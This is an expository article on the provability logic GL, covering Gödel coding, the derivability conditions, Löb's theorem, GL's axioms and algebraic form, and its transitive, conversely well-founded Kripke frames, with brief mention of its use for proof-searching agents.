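# Provability logic GL: its relational and topological semantics, and its use for agents that reason about their own proofs

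## Background: how a theory can speak about its own proofs

Provability logic is the part of modal logic that studies what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs. A modal logic adds an operator □, traditionally read as "necessarily", to "and", "or", "not" and "if". In provability logic, □A means that A is provable in one fixed theory, usually Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers. The central system is GL, named after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, and logicians in several countries worked out its main results in the 1970s. Provability logic interests philosophers partly because provability in a fixed theory has a single unproblematic meaning, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic* points out, necessity and knowledge lack. More recently, researchers have used GL to analyse computer programs that choose their actions by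 looking for proofs, including proofs about those actions.

### Formal theories and Peano arithmetic

A formal theory consists of an exactly specified language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A machine must be able to check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. "The theory T proves A", in symbols T ⊢ A, means only that a proof of A in T exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

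Peano arithmetic (PA) has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and successor, where x′ is the number after x. A few axioms govern these symbols, among them x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. The rest are induction axioms, one for every formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. There are infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given formula is one of them is routine.

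For example, the statement that 0 + x = x for every x can be proved by induction. The corresponding axiom, x + 0 = x, has the zero on the other side, but it gives the case x = 0. If 0 + x = x, then 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′, so the statement also holds for x′.

### Coding sentences as numbers

PA's variables range over numbers, and nothing in its vocabulary refers to sentences or proofs. Gödel solved this problem in 1931 by assigning every formula a number. In a toy version of his scheme, let the symbol "0" have code 1 and the symbol "=" have code 2, and turn a string of symbols into a product of successive primes raised to those codes. The formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be numbered in the same way. Many other codings would work equally well. The essential requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia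 of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that one can pass mechanically from expression to number and back. The number of A is usually written ⌜A⌝.

Because proof-checking is mechanical, "p codes a proof of the formula coded by x" is a computable relation between two numbers. PA has a formula for it, Proof(p, x), and for any two particular numbers PA proves either that the relation holds or that it fails, whichever is the case. The provability predicate puts an existential quantifier in front:

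Prov(x) = "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)".

The quantifier makes the predicate lopsided. If A has a proof, a search through the numbers will eventually reach its code, and PA can confirm the find by calculation. If A has no proof, the search simply never stops, and no finite calculation certifies that it never will. So PA proves Prov(⌜A⌝) for every theorem A, but it does not in general prove ¬Prov(⌜A⌝) when A is not a theorem. (In fact it never does, as the second incompleteness theorem will show.)

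### Truth, provability and consistency

Much confusion about Gödel's theorems comes from running together three properties.

A sentence is *true* if it correctly describes the natural numbers, whether or not anyone can prove it. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is true even though PA does not prove it. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written that way too. Replacing every 2 by a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, replacing every 3 by a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after that, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it also reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 120 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, with methods that go beyond PA, that every such sequence ends at 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove this.

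A sentence is provable or unprovable only relative to a theory. PA proves that 0 + x = x for all x, but it does not prove Goodstein's theorem. A theory that takes Goodstein's theorem as an axiom proves it in one line. No incompleteness theorem gives a sentence that is unprovable in every theory.

A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Consistency is weaker than soundness, because a consistent theory can prove a false sentence. For example, adding the false axiom "some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0" to PA gives a consistent theory. If it were inconsistent, PA would prove Goodstein's theorem by reductio, but PA does not prove that theorem. We assume from here on that PA is sound.

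### The derivability conditions

From here on □A abbreviates Prov(⌜A⌝), so that a formula with boxes is shorthand for a sentence of arithmetic. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. Nearly everything in provability logic rests on three facts about the box, the derivability conditions:

1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. Whatever PA proves, PA proves to be provable.
2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its antecedent are both provable, so is the consequent.
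3. PA ⊢ □A → □□A. If A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The first condition holds because any proof of A has a code number, which PA can check. The second holds because joining two proofs and adding a line for the inference gives a new proof, and PA can verify this fact about lists. The third takes the most work to prove because the argument for the first condition must be carried out inside PA.

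The first condition lets one pass from a theorem A to the theorem □A, but not from the mere assumption that A is true. It differs from the implication A → □A, which would mean that every truth is provable. That implication fails for Goodstein's theorem, which is true but not provable in PA. The converse implication, □A → A, is called a reflection principle and means that if PA proves A, then A is true. Löb's theorem describes which instances of this principle PA can prove.

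### The diagonal lemma and "I am not provable"

Coding also lets a sentence refer, by way of its number, to itself. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Let sub(k, n) be the code of the formula obtained by taking the formula with code k and replacing its variable with the numeral for n. This function is computable, so PA can work with it. Let f be the code of the formula A(sub(x, x)), and let D be the sentence A(sub(f, f)), which results from replacing x with the numeral for f. By the definition of sub, the code of D is sub(f, f). So D applies A to a term whose value is D's own code, and PA can verify this by calculation. Programmers use the same trick to write a program that prints its own source code.

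Gödel needed only one case of the diagonal lemma, and sources disagree about who first stated the general version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Rudolf Carnap in 1934, while Smoryński, in a history of the lemma, lists J. Barkley Rosser's explicit statement of 1939 as the next step after Gödel.

Gödel took A(x) to be "x is not provable". The lemma then gives a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, which people usually read as "I am not provable". If PA proved G, it would prove □G by the first derivability condition and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. PA does not prove ¬G either, because ¬G is false and PA is sound. PA is therefore incomplete, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for PA. Rosser showed in 1936 that, with a variant of G, it is enough to assume that PA is consistent.

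The gloss deserves some suspicion because the lemma provides only a provable equivalence between two sentences. That is enough for provability logic, but it is much weaker than sameness of meaning. In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, Halbach and Visser examine what it could mean for an arithmetical sentence to ascribe a property to itself. They describe how the behaviour of such sentences depends on the coding, the formula chosen to express the property, and the way the fixed point is constructed.

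### The second incompleteness theorem

The arithmetic sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA, which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. Likewise, no consistent formal theory that contains enough arithmetic proves its own consistency.

The proof repeats the argument about G inside PA:

1. PA ⊢ □G → □¬□G, from G → ¬□G by the first two conditions.
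2. PA ⊢ □G → □□G, by the third condition.
3. PA ⊢ □G → □⊥, since □G now yields proofs of both □G and its negation.
4. PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G, by contraposing line 3 and using the equivalence between G and ¬□G.

If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would therefore prove G, and a consistent PA does not.

None of this casts doubt on PA. Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency in 1936 using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers, and the theorem implies only that PA cannot prove this induction principle. The theorem depends on how one writes the provability predicate. Rosser's variant counts A as provable when A has a proof and no proof of ¬A has a smaller code. If PA is consistent, this predicate is true of the same numbers as the ordinary one. Yet PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, because it has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 and only finitely many smaller numbers to rule out. Rosser's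 predicate must therefore violate at least one of the derivability conditions, and standard provability logic does not apply to it.

### Reading boxes, and the theories PA+n

The modal language consists of ⊥, variables p, q and so on for arbitrary sentences, the usual connectives, and □. Each □ means "PA proves that", so □□p means "PA proves that PA proves that p". The formula ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A and means that A is consistent with PA.

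| Formula | In English | True? | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | PA is inconsistent | no | no |
| ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent | yes | no |
| □□⊥ | PA proves that PA is inconsistent | no | no |
| ¬□□⊥ | PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent | yes | no |
| □⊥ → □□⊥ | If PA is inconsistent, PA proves that it is | yes | yes |

□□⊥ does not reduce to □⊥, because a theory can prove its own inconsistency and still be consistent. Since PA does not prove ¬□⊥, one can add □⊥ to PA as an axiom without creating a contradiction. The resulting theory is consistent, but it proves the false statement that it is inconsistent.

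One can also add to PA the true axiom that PA is consistent, then repeat the step with each new theory. Let PA+0 be PA, and let PA+(n+1) be PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. So PA+1 is PA with the axiom ¬□⊥. Adding a sentence to PA produces a contradiction exactly when PA proves that sentence's negation, so PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, which is written □□⊥. The consistency of PA+1 is therefore ¬□□⊥, and in general the consistency of PA+n is ¬□…□⊥ with n + 1 boxes. By the second incompleteness theorem, each theory is strictly stronger than the one before.

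The extra strength of PA+1 matters even for trivial sentences. PA proves that 2 + 2 ≠ 5, but it does not prove that PA has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 does prove that PA has no such proof. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this distinction essential to their work on programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs in PA and in the theories above it.

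### Gödel's remark and Henkin's question

Gödel treated provability as a modality in a two-page note published in 1933. He was interpreting intuitionistic logic, in which truth amounts to having a proof, and used an operator B for "provable" that obeyed the axiom Bp → p. The note ends with a warning, quoted by Halbach and Visser in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), that B cannot mean provability in a particular formal system that contains arithmetic. If it did, the system would prove B(0 ≠ 0) → 0 ≠ 0, and therefore its own consistency. Gödel left open what B did mean, and Artemov later answered that question in *Explicit Provability and Constructive Semantics* with a logic that names proofs explicitly. The logic of provability in a fixed system came later than Gödel's note, from a different question.

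Gödel's sentence G amounts to "I am not provable". In 1952, Leon Henkin asked in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable. The reasoning that settled G does not settle H. H would be true if provable and false if unprovable, and both possibilities seem coherent.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula that expresses provability. He required that PA prove the formula of a number exactly when that number codes a theorem. Henkin suggested a simple formula that meets this requirement, "x is provable and x ≠ t", where t denotes the code of the sentence obtained by substituting t for x. PA refutes that sentence because it contains t ≠ t, so excluding t leaves out no theorem. A similar formula, "x is provable or x = t", makes the corresponding sentence trivially provable.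 In a review the next year, Henkin did not accept that such formulas express provability, even though they are true of the right numbers, and noted that the question about the standard predicate was still open.

Löb (1955) solved Henkin's problem in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*. Löb listed conditions that the standard predicate satisfies and proved that Henkin's sentence is always provable under them. Later logicians simplified these conditions to the three above. The paper also contains a more general result, now called Löb's theorem: if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. Henkin's sentence H is a special case, since H ↔ □H implies □H → H. Löb credited the general formulation to an anonymous referee, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he was that referee.

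Henkin's question also arises for a program that acts on what it can prove, because a proof that the program will take some action may be what causes it to take that action. Patrick LaVictoire, in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), a set of notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says this self-reference is why Löb's 1955 theorem keeps reappearing in work on programs that consider their own output or design their successors.

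## Löb's theorem and the axioms of GL

If PA proves A, it also proves the reflection principle □A → A, because an implication follows from its consequent. Conversely, by Löb's theorem, if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

### The proof

Suppose PA ⊢ □A → A. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then A" gives a sentence B such that PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A). Informally, B means "if PA proves this sentence, then A". Each line below is a theorem of PA.

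1. B → (□B → A), one half of the diagonal equivalence.
2. □(B → (□B → A)), from line 1 by the first derivability condition.
3. □B → □(□B → A), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □B → (□□B → □A), from line 3 by the second condition.
5. □B → □□B, by the third condition.
6. □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A → A, by hypothesis.
8. □B → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. B, from line 8 and the other half of the diagonal equivalence.
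10. □B, from line 9 by the first condition.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* arranges the proof in nearly the same way. Löb took four conditions from a 1939 book by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and derived a fifth from them, which justifies line 5. The proof uses the hypothesis about A only at line 7, so PA proves □B → □A for every sentence A, whether or not PA proves the reflection principle for A.

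### Gödel's second theorem as a special case, and back again

When A is ⊥, the sentence □A → A becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. Löb's theorem then states that if PA proves its own consistency, PA proves ⊥. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The converse derivation applies the second incompleteness theorem to PA + ¬A, which is PA with the extra axiom ¬A. Suppose again that PA ⊢ □A → A. By contraposition, PA ⊢ ¬A → ¬□A, so PA + ¬A proves ¬□A. PA + ¬A is inconsistent exactly when PA proves A, and PA proves this equivalence. So ¬□A expresses the consistency of PA + ¬A, which means PA + ¬A proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + ¬A is inconsistent, and therefore PA proves A.

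Sevilla Molina's *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* gives both derivations in a few lines but skips the step that identifies ¬□A with the consistency of PA + ¬A. The argument needs this step because ¬□A is on its face a statement about PA, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not stop a theory from proving that a weaker theory is consistent.

It is uncertain who first noticed the converse. In a mailing-list post titled *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, Kadvany (2012) reported that the logician George Boolos credited it to a conversation with Saul Kripke. Smoryński (2012), replying under the same title, recalled rediscovering the proof at a conference in about 1974, where Dana Scott said that Kreisel had found it a couple of decades earlier. Kreisel, when asked, denied ever having seen it.

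### Curry's paradox and the step that blocks it

Löb's proof resembles an argument that seems to prove any sentence. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then Santa Claus exists", and suppose that C is true. Then the conditional and its antecedent both hold, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is C itself. So C is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Haskell Curry published the first modern paradox of this kind in 1942.

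Curry's and Löb's arguments differ in how they reach the conditional "if the sentence has the property, then A" (line 8 in Löb's proof). In Curry's argument, if C is true, then C holds, and A follows at once. In Löb's, the provability of B implies only that A is provable (line 6), and deriving A from that requires the hypothesis □A → A. The corresponding principle for truth, "if A is true, then A", seems to hold automatically for every sentence, so Curry's argument would prove every sentence. Löb's argument proves a particular A only once □A → A has been established for it. No arithmetical formula defines truth, so Curry's argument cannot be carried out in PA.

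Löb's paper contains a version of Curry's paradox, added at Henkin's suggestion. Löb remarked that it doesn't use the word "not", so it can also expose inconsistency in systems that lack negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* quotes Johan van Benthem, who saw a "strange anti-parallel" between Gödel's work and Löb's. Gödel turned a known paradox about truth into a theorem about provability, whereas Löb's theorem came first and led to the paradox.

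Both arguments also use one assumption twice. In Löb's proof, that assumption is □B, which line 4 uses once directly and once, through line 5, to obtain □□B. The principle that permits this reuse is called contraction. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, identify contraction for boxed formulas as an essential ingredient of Gödel's argument. They construct a modal logic without contraction that has self-referential sentences and satisfies the derivability conditions, but the second incompleteness theorem fails in it. PA's logic is classical and includes contraction, so the theorem still applies to PA.

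### The axioms and rules of GL

GL keeps this reasoning about □ and leaves out the arithmetic. Its axioms are all formulas of the following forms:

- every propositional tautology, including those that contain boxes, such as □p → □p;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom;
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom.

GL has two inference rules. Modus ponens gives B from A and A → B, and necessitation gives □A from A. Necessitation applies only to theorems, not to temporary assumptions.

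Necessitation is the first derivability condition, and the distribution axiom is the second. PA also proves every instance of Löb's axiom. The sentence B from the proof above is equivalent to □B → A. Since A implies □B → A, A implies B, and so □A implies □B by the first two conditions. Line 6 gives the converse, so □A and □B are equivalent, and B is therefore equivalent to □A → A. Hence □(□A → A) implies □B, which implies □A by line 6.

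According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb's axiom first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley that was about the logical basis of ethics and did not consider arithmetic.

GL proves □◇A → □⊥ for every formula A. Since ⊥ → ¬A is a tautology, GL proves □⊥ → □¬A, and by contraposition ◇A → ¬□⊥. Necessitation and distribution then give □◇A → □¬□⊥. Since ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, Löb's axiom gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥, and the result follows. In arithmetic, this means that if PA proves that some sentence is consistent with PA, then PA is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it never proves of any sentence that it is unprovable in PA.

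### Deriving □A → □□A

The third derivability condition is missing from the list because GL can prove it. The proof applies Löb's axiom to A ∧ □A, abbreviated here as C.

1. C → A and C → □A, both tautologies.
2. □C → □A and □C → □□A, from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. A → (□C → C). Given A and □C, line 2 supplies □A, and A together with □A is C.
4. □A → □(□C → C), from line 3 by necessitation and distribution.
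5. □(□C → C) → □C, by Löb's axiom.
6. □A → □C, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A → □□A, from line 6 and the second half of line 2.

Modal logicians call this formula axiom 4. The derivation cannot replace a proof of the third condition for PA, because the proof that PA satisfies Löb's axiom uses that condition.

### The rule and the axiom

By Löb's theorem, if a system proves □A → A, then it also proves A. Löb's axiom is the corresponding implication inside the system, □(□A → A) → □A, which also applies when □(□A → A) is only an assumption.

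Löb's rule follows from Löb's axiom. If GL proves □A → A, necessitation gives □(□A → A), the axiom gives □A, and modus ponens gives A. *Dual-Context Calculi for Modal Logic* (2016) proves a more general version in a constructive form of GL, without using the law of excluded middle. If A follows from □A together with some assumptions and their boxed forms, then □A follows from the boxed assumptions alone.

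The converse needs axiom 4. Let K be the basic modal logic, with GL's rules and all its axioms except Löb's, and let K4 be K with axiom 4. Write X for □A → A and L for □X → □A, which is Löb's axiom for A. K4 proves the following:

1. □L → (□□X → □□A), by distribution.
2. □X → □□X, by axiom 4.
3. □X → (□□A → □A), by distribution.
4. □L → (□X → □A), from lines 1 to 3.

Line 4 is □L → L, so Löb's rule yields L. Adding either the rule or the axiom to K4 therefore gives GL. Over K, the two additions give different logics, because K is closed under the rule but does not prove the axiom.

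### GL among the modal logics

T, S4 and S5 are standard logics of necessity, and many logics of knowledge (epistemic logics) build on them. T is K with the reflection principle, S4 is T with axiom 4, and S5 is S4 with ◇A → □◇A.

| Logic | □A → A | □A → □□A | ◇A → □◇A | Löb's axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | no | no | no | no |
| K4 | no | yes | no | no |
| T | yes | no | no | no |
| S4 | yes | yes | no | no |
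| S5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| GL | no | yes | no | yes |

Two trivial readings of the box separate GL from S5. If □A means A, every theorem of S5 becomes a tautology, but Löb's axiom becomes (A → A) → A, which is false when A is false. If □A is true for every A, every theorem of GL becomes a tautology, but the reflection principle □A → A is false when A is false. Every theorem of K4 becomes a tautology under both readings. The first reading shows that S5 is consistent, and the second shows that GL is.

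The second reading has an arithmetical counterpart, the formula "x codes a sentence". *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* includes an exercise to show that this formula satisfies all three derivability conditions. So neither the conditions nor the axioms of GL single out provability.

The last principle in the table that GL lacks, ◇A → □◇A, is false of PA. When A is a tautology, it means that if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. On frames, the structures of linked worlds used to interpret modal logics, Löb's axiom rules out infinite chains in which each world is linked to the next.

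### The clash with reflection

GL and T are each consistent, but their axioms cannot be combined. Adding the reflection principle to GL as an axiom gives a contradiction in four lines:

1. □⊥ → ⊥, by reflection.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □⊥, from line 2 by Löb's axiom.
4. ⊥, from lines 1 and 3.

A single instance of reflection is enough to cause the problem. Line 1 is true on its own. The problem arises at line 2, which treats the consistency of PA as a theorem of PA.

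This rules out reading □ as truth or as knowledge. If □ meant truth, □A and A would be equivalent for every A. If it meant knowledge, A would not have to imply □A, since truths can be unknown, but □A would still imply A, since nobody can know something false. Epistemic logics therefore usually adopt □A → A as an axiom, and by necessitation the knower also knows this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is misguided to compare the strength of provability and knowledge or to combine them in one modal system.

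*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that Löb's theorem also holds for knowledge if knowledge meets the same conditions. S4 satisfies all three derivability conditions, but Löb's argument fails there because S4 does not guarantee a sentence B equivalent to □B → A.

The problem recurs once a language can form such sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) gives a version for knowability. Let D be the sentence "if D is knowable, then A", and assume that whatever is knowable is true and that every theorem is knowable. If D is knowable, then D is true, so A follows. This proves D, so D is knowable, and therefore A holds. The argument works for any sentence A. It is a form of the paradox of the Knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Anyone who treats knowledge as a predicate of sentences in a language like PA's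 must give up one of these assumptions or weaken the logic.

### "PA proves only truths, so PA should prove □A → A"

The premise of this argument is correct. Since PA is sound, □A → A is true for every A. But the conclusion requires PA to prove every sentence of this form, and soundness does not guarantee that.

| A | Why □A → A is true | Does PA prove □A → A? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | A is true | yes, because PA proves A |
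| Goodstein's theorem | A is true | no |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | PA does not prove A | no |

PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove □A → A when A is Goodstein's theorem. In the last row, PA refutes A, so □A → A is equivalent in PA to ¬□A, which, as already noted, PA does not prove.

The argument may be intended to show that if PA proves □A, then PA proves A, which is correct. PA is sound, so □A is true, which means that a proof of A exists. This inference starts from □A as a theorem, whereas to prove the implication □A → A, PA would have to derive A from the mere assumption that A is provable.

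The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in *Inference* (2021), finds the standard account unsatisfying. He argues that instances of □A → A seem true by the meaning of "prove", since to prove something is to establish it, and that one should therefore expect some axiom system for arithmetic to prove them all. Such a system would have to block Löb's proof by giving up contraction or modus ponens. Priest points to inconsistent arithmetics, based on logics in which a contradiction does not entail everything, that prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □A → A without proving every sentence. It is unknown whether they prove Henkin's sentence.

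These systems exist, but they prove both Gödel's sentence G and its negation, and they lack modus ponens. The appeal to the meaning of "prove" is also weaker than it looks, because □ refers to derivation from one particular list of axioms. Trusting that list is a further belief, which one can express by adding every sentence of the form □A → A to PA. The new theory proves reflection for PA but, by Löb's theorem, not for itself.

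### Magari algebras

The same principles can be written as equations. Treat two sentences as the same element if PA proves them equivalent, and write x ≤ y if PA proves that x implies y. The result is a Boolean algebra, in which ∧, ∨ and ¬ obey the usual laws. By itself it reveals little about the theory, because every consistent theory of this kind gives the same algebra up to isomorphism. The operation ◇ adds the missing information by taking a sentence φ to the sentence "PA + φ is consistent". As Beklemishev and Gabelaia (2018), in *Topological interpretations of provability logic*, explain, it satisfies three identities:

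- ◇⊥ = ⊥
- ◇(x ∨ y) = ◇x ∨ ◇y
- ◇x = ◇(x ∧ ¬◇x)

A Boolean algebra with an operation that obeys these identities is called a Magari algebra, after Roberto Magari. Angus Macintyre and Harold Simmons independently developed the same algebraic approach.

The third identity is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let x be the sentence φ. The left side means that PA + φ is consistent. The right side means that PA + φ remains consistent after adding the axiom "PA + φ is inconsistent", which is equivalent to PA + φ not proving its own consistency. So the identity means that PA + φ is consistent exactly when it does not prove its own consistency. When φ is a tautology, this is the theorem for PA.

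Replacing x with ¬x and negating both sides gives □x = □(□x → x). The right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom, and the other direction is trivial. This argument repeats the earlier derivation of Löb's theorem, which applied Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to PA + ¬A.

In algebraic form, axiom 4 is ◇◇x ≤ ◇x. The proof uses y = x ∨ ◇x, the dual of A ∧ □A. Since ◇x ≤ y, we have ◇◇x ≤ ◇y. By the third identity, ◇y = ◇(y ∧ ¬◇y). Since x ≤ y, we also have ◇x ≤ ◇y, so ◇x ∧ ¬◇y = 0 and therefore y ∧ ¬◇y ≤ x. It follows that ◇y ≤ ◇x, and hence ◇◇x ≤ ◇x.

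## Relational semantics: transitive frames without infinite ascending chains

To show that GL does not prove a formula, we need an interpretation that makes every theorem of GL true and that formula false, because failing to find a derivation does not show that none exists. The trivial readings of □ in the last section provide such an interpretation for a few formulas. Relational semantics, which Saul Kripke and others developed in the late 1950s and early 1960s, provides one for every formula that GL does not prove.

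### Frames, models and validity

A frame is a non-empty set of worlds with an accessibility relation R between them. If xRy, then x *sees* y. A world may see many worlds, itself, or none at all. A model is a frame with a valuation, which fixes the worlds at which each variable is true. The truth values of all other formulas at a world x follow by these rules:

- ⊥ is false at x.
- A → B is false at x if A is true and B is false there, and true otherwise.
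- □A is true at x if A is true at every world that x sees.
- ◇A is true at x if A is true at some world that x sees.

A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every valuation.

If no world is accessible from x, □A is true at x for every A, so □⊥ is true there. In the arithmetical reading, □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, but adding it to PA still gives a consistent theory.

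Every theorem of K is valid on every frame. The distribution axiom is valid because if A → B and A are both true at every world accessible from x, then so is B. Necessitation preserves validity because if A is true at every world, then so is □A. A frame therefore validates all of GL exactly when it validates Löb's axiom.

### The frames that validate Löb's axiom

A relation R is transitive if xRy and yRz together imply xRz. It is conversely well-founded if there is no infinite chain x₀Rx₁Rx₂R… The worlds in a chain may repeat, so a world related to itself produces an infinite chain. A frame validates □(□p → p) → □p exactly when its relation is transitive and conversely well-founded.

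Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p, holds at every world of a frame whose relation R is transitive and conversely well-founded. It holds trivially where □p is true, so suppose that □p is false at x. Let S be the nonempty set of worlds that x sees and at which p is false. Some world y in S sees no member of S, since otherwise one could step from member to member forever. By transitivity, x sees every world that y sees. None of those worlds is in S, so p is true at all of them. Therefore □p is true at y, but p is false there, so □p → p is false at y. Since x sees y, □(□p → p) is false at x, and Löb's axiom holds there.

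Every frame that validates Löb's axiom is transitive. Suppose instead that xRy and yRz but x does not see z. Make p false at y and z and true everywhere else. Then □p is false at x, because x sees y. Among the worlds that x sees, p is false only at y, and □p is also false there because y sees z. So □p → p is true at every world that x sees, and Löb's axiom fails at x.

*From the axiom to converse well-foundedness.* Suppose there is an infinite chain x₀Rx₁Rx₂R… Make p false at the worlds on the chain and true everywhere else. Each world on the chain has a successor on the chain, where p is false, so □p is false at each of these worlds and □p → p is true. Off the chain, □p → p is true because p is. So □(□p → p) is true at x₀ while □p is false, and Löb's axiom fails again.

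Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022), in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, verified this theorem with the proof checker HOL Light. They note that first-order logic cannot express converse well-foundedness, because its quantifiers range over worlds but not sets of worlds. A modal formula can express it because validity means truth under every valuation, and a valuation of p can pick out any set of worlds.

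### Why "transitive and irreflexive" is not enough

A finite transitive frame is conversely well-founded exactly when it is irreflexive, meaning that no world is accessible from itself. An infinite ascending chain in a finite frame must return to some world x, and transitivity then implies xRx. Many summaries describe the frames of GL as transitive and irreflexive, which is correct for finite frames.

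An infinite frame can be transitive and irreflexive without validating GL. Let the worlds be the natural numbers, and let each number see all larger ones, which gives a transitive and irreflexive relation. Let p be false everywhere. Every number sees a larger one at which p is false, so □p is false everywhere. Then □p → p is true everywhere, and so is □(□p → p). Löb's axiom is therefore false at every number. It fails because of the infinite chain 0, 1, 2, …, not because of the size of the frame. If each number sees all smaller ones instead, every chain ends and the frame validates GL.

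No modal formula is valid on exactly the irreflexive frames. Let w be the only world in a frame, let w see itself, and fix any valuation on this frame. On the natural numbers, where each number sees all larger numbers, let every variable have the same truth value at each number as it has at w. By induction on the length of A, a formula A is true at each number exactly when it is true at w. For example, □B is true at a number exactly when B is true at all larger numbers. By the induction hypothesis, this holds exactly when B is true at w, the only world that w sees, and hence exactly when □B is true at w. So any formula valid on the natural numbers, which form an irreflexive frame, is also valid on the one-world frame, which is not irreflexive.

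The same construction works for any transitive frame. We replace each world x by copies (x, 0), (x, 1), (x, 2) and so on, and relate (x, m) to (y, n) when xRy and m < n. The new frame is transitive and irreflexive, and the same formulas are true at each copy of x as at x. The logic of all transitive irreflexive frames is therefore the logic of all transitive frames, K4, which does not contain Löb's axiom.

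### Two countermodels

GL's theorems are valid on every transitive, conversely well-founded frame, so we can show that GL does not prove a formula by finding one model on such a frame where the formula is false at some world.

The reflection principle □p → p fails in a model with a single world that has no successors and where p is false. This model matches the earlier reading on which □A is true for every A.

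The formula □p ∨ □¬p means that PA proves or refutes p. Let x see two worlds y and z, neither of which sees anything, and let p be true at y and false at z. Then □p is false at x because p is false at z, and □¬p is false at x because p is true at y.

This second model also refutes a subtler principle, □(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p), meaning that if PA proves that it decides p, then it does decide p. Every formula of the form □A is true at y and z, so □(□p ∨ □¬p) is true at x, but □p ∨ □¬p is false there. Maggesi and Perini Brogi used this formula to test a program that either proves a formula in GL or builds a countermodel, and the program correctly returned a countermodel.

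These models show only that GL fails to prove a formula. Concluding that PA fails to prove some arithmetical instance of that formula requires Solovay's theorem, whose proof translates finite models of this kind into arithmetic.

### Height

The height of a world is the length of the longest chain of steps upward from it. A world with no successors has height 0. In the second countermodel, y and z have height 0 and x has height 1. Every world of a finite transitive irreflexive frame has a height, since no chain can contain the same world twice.

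Let □ⁿ⊥ stand for ⊥ preceded by n boxes. In such a frame, □ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly the worlds of height less than n. This holds for n = 0 because ⊥ is true nowhere and no height is negative. If it holds for n, then □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true at x exactly when every world that x sees has height less than n, which means that x has height less than n + 1.

| Height of the world | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ | Arithmetical reading |
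|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | PA is inconsistent |
| 1 | false | true | true | PA is consistent, but PA+1 is not |
| 2 | false | false | true | PA+1 is consistent, but PA+2 is not |
| 3 | false | false | false | PA+2 is consistent, but PA+3 is not |

No two of the formulas ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥, … are equivalent in GL, because a long enough chain contains a world where one is true and the other is false. Every PA+n is consistent, so no row of the table describes the actual situation of PA, however far one extends the table.

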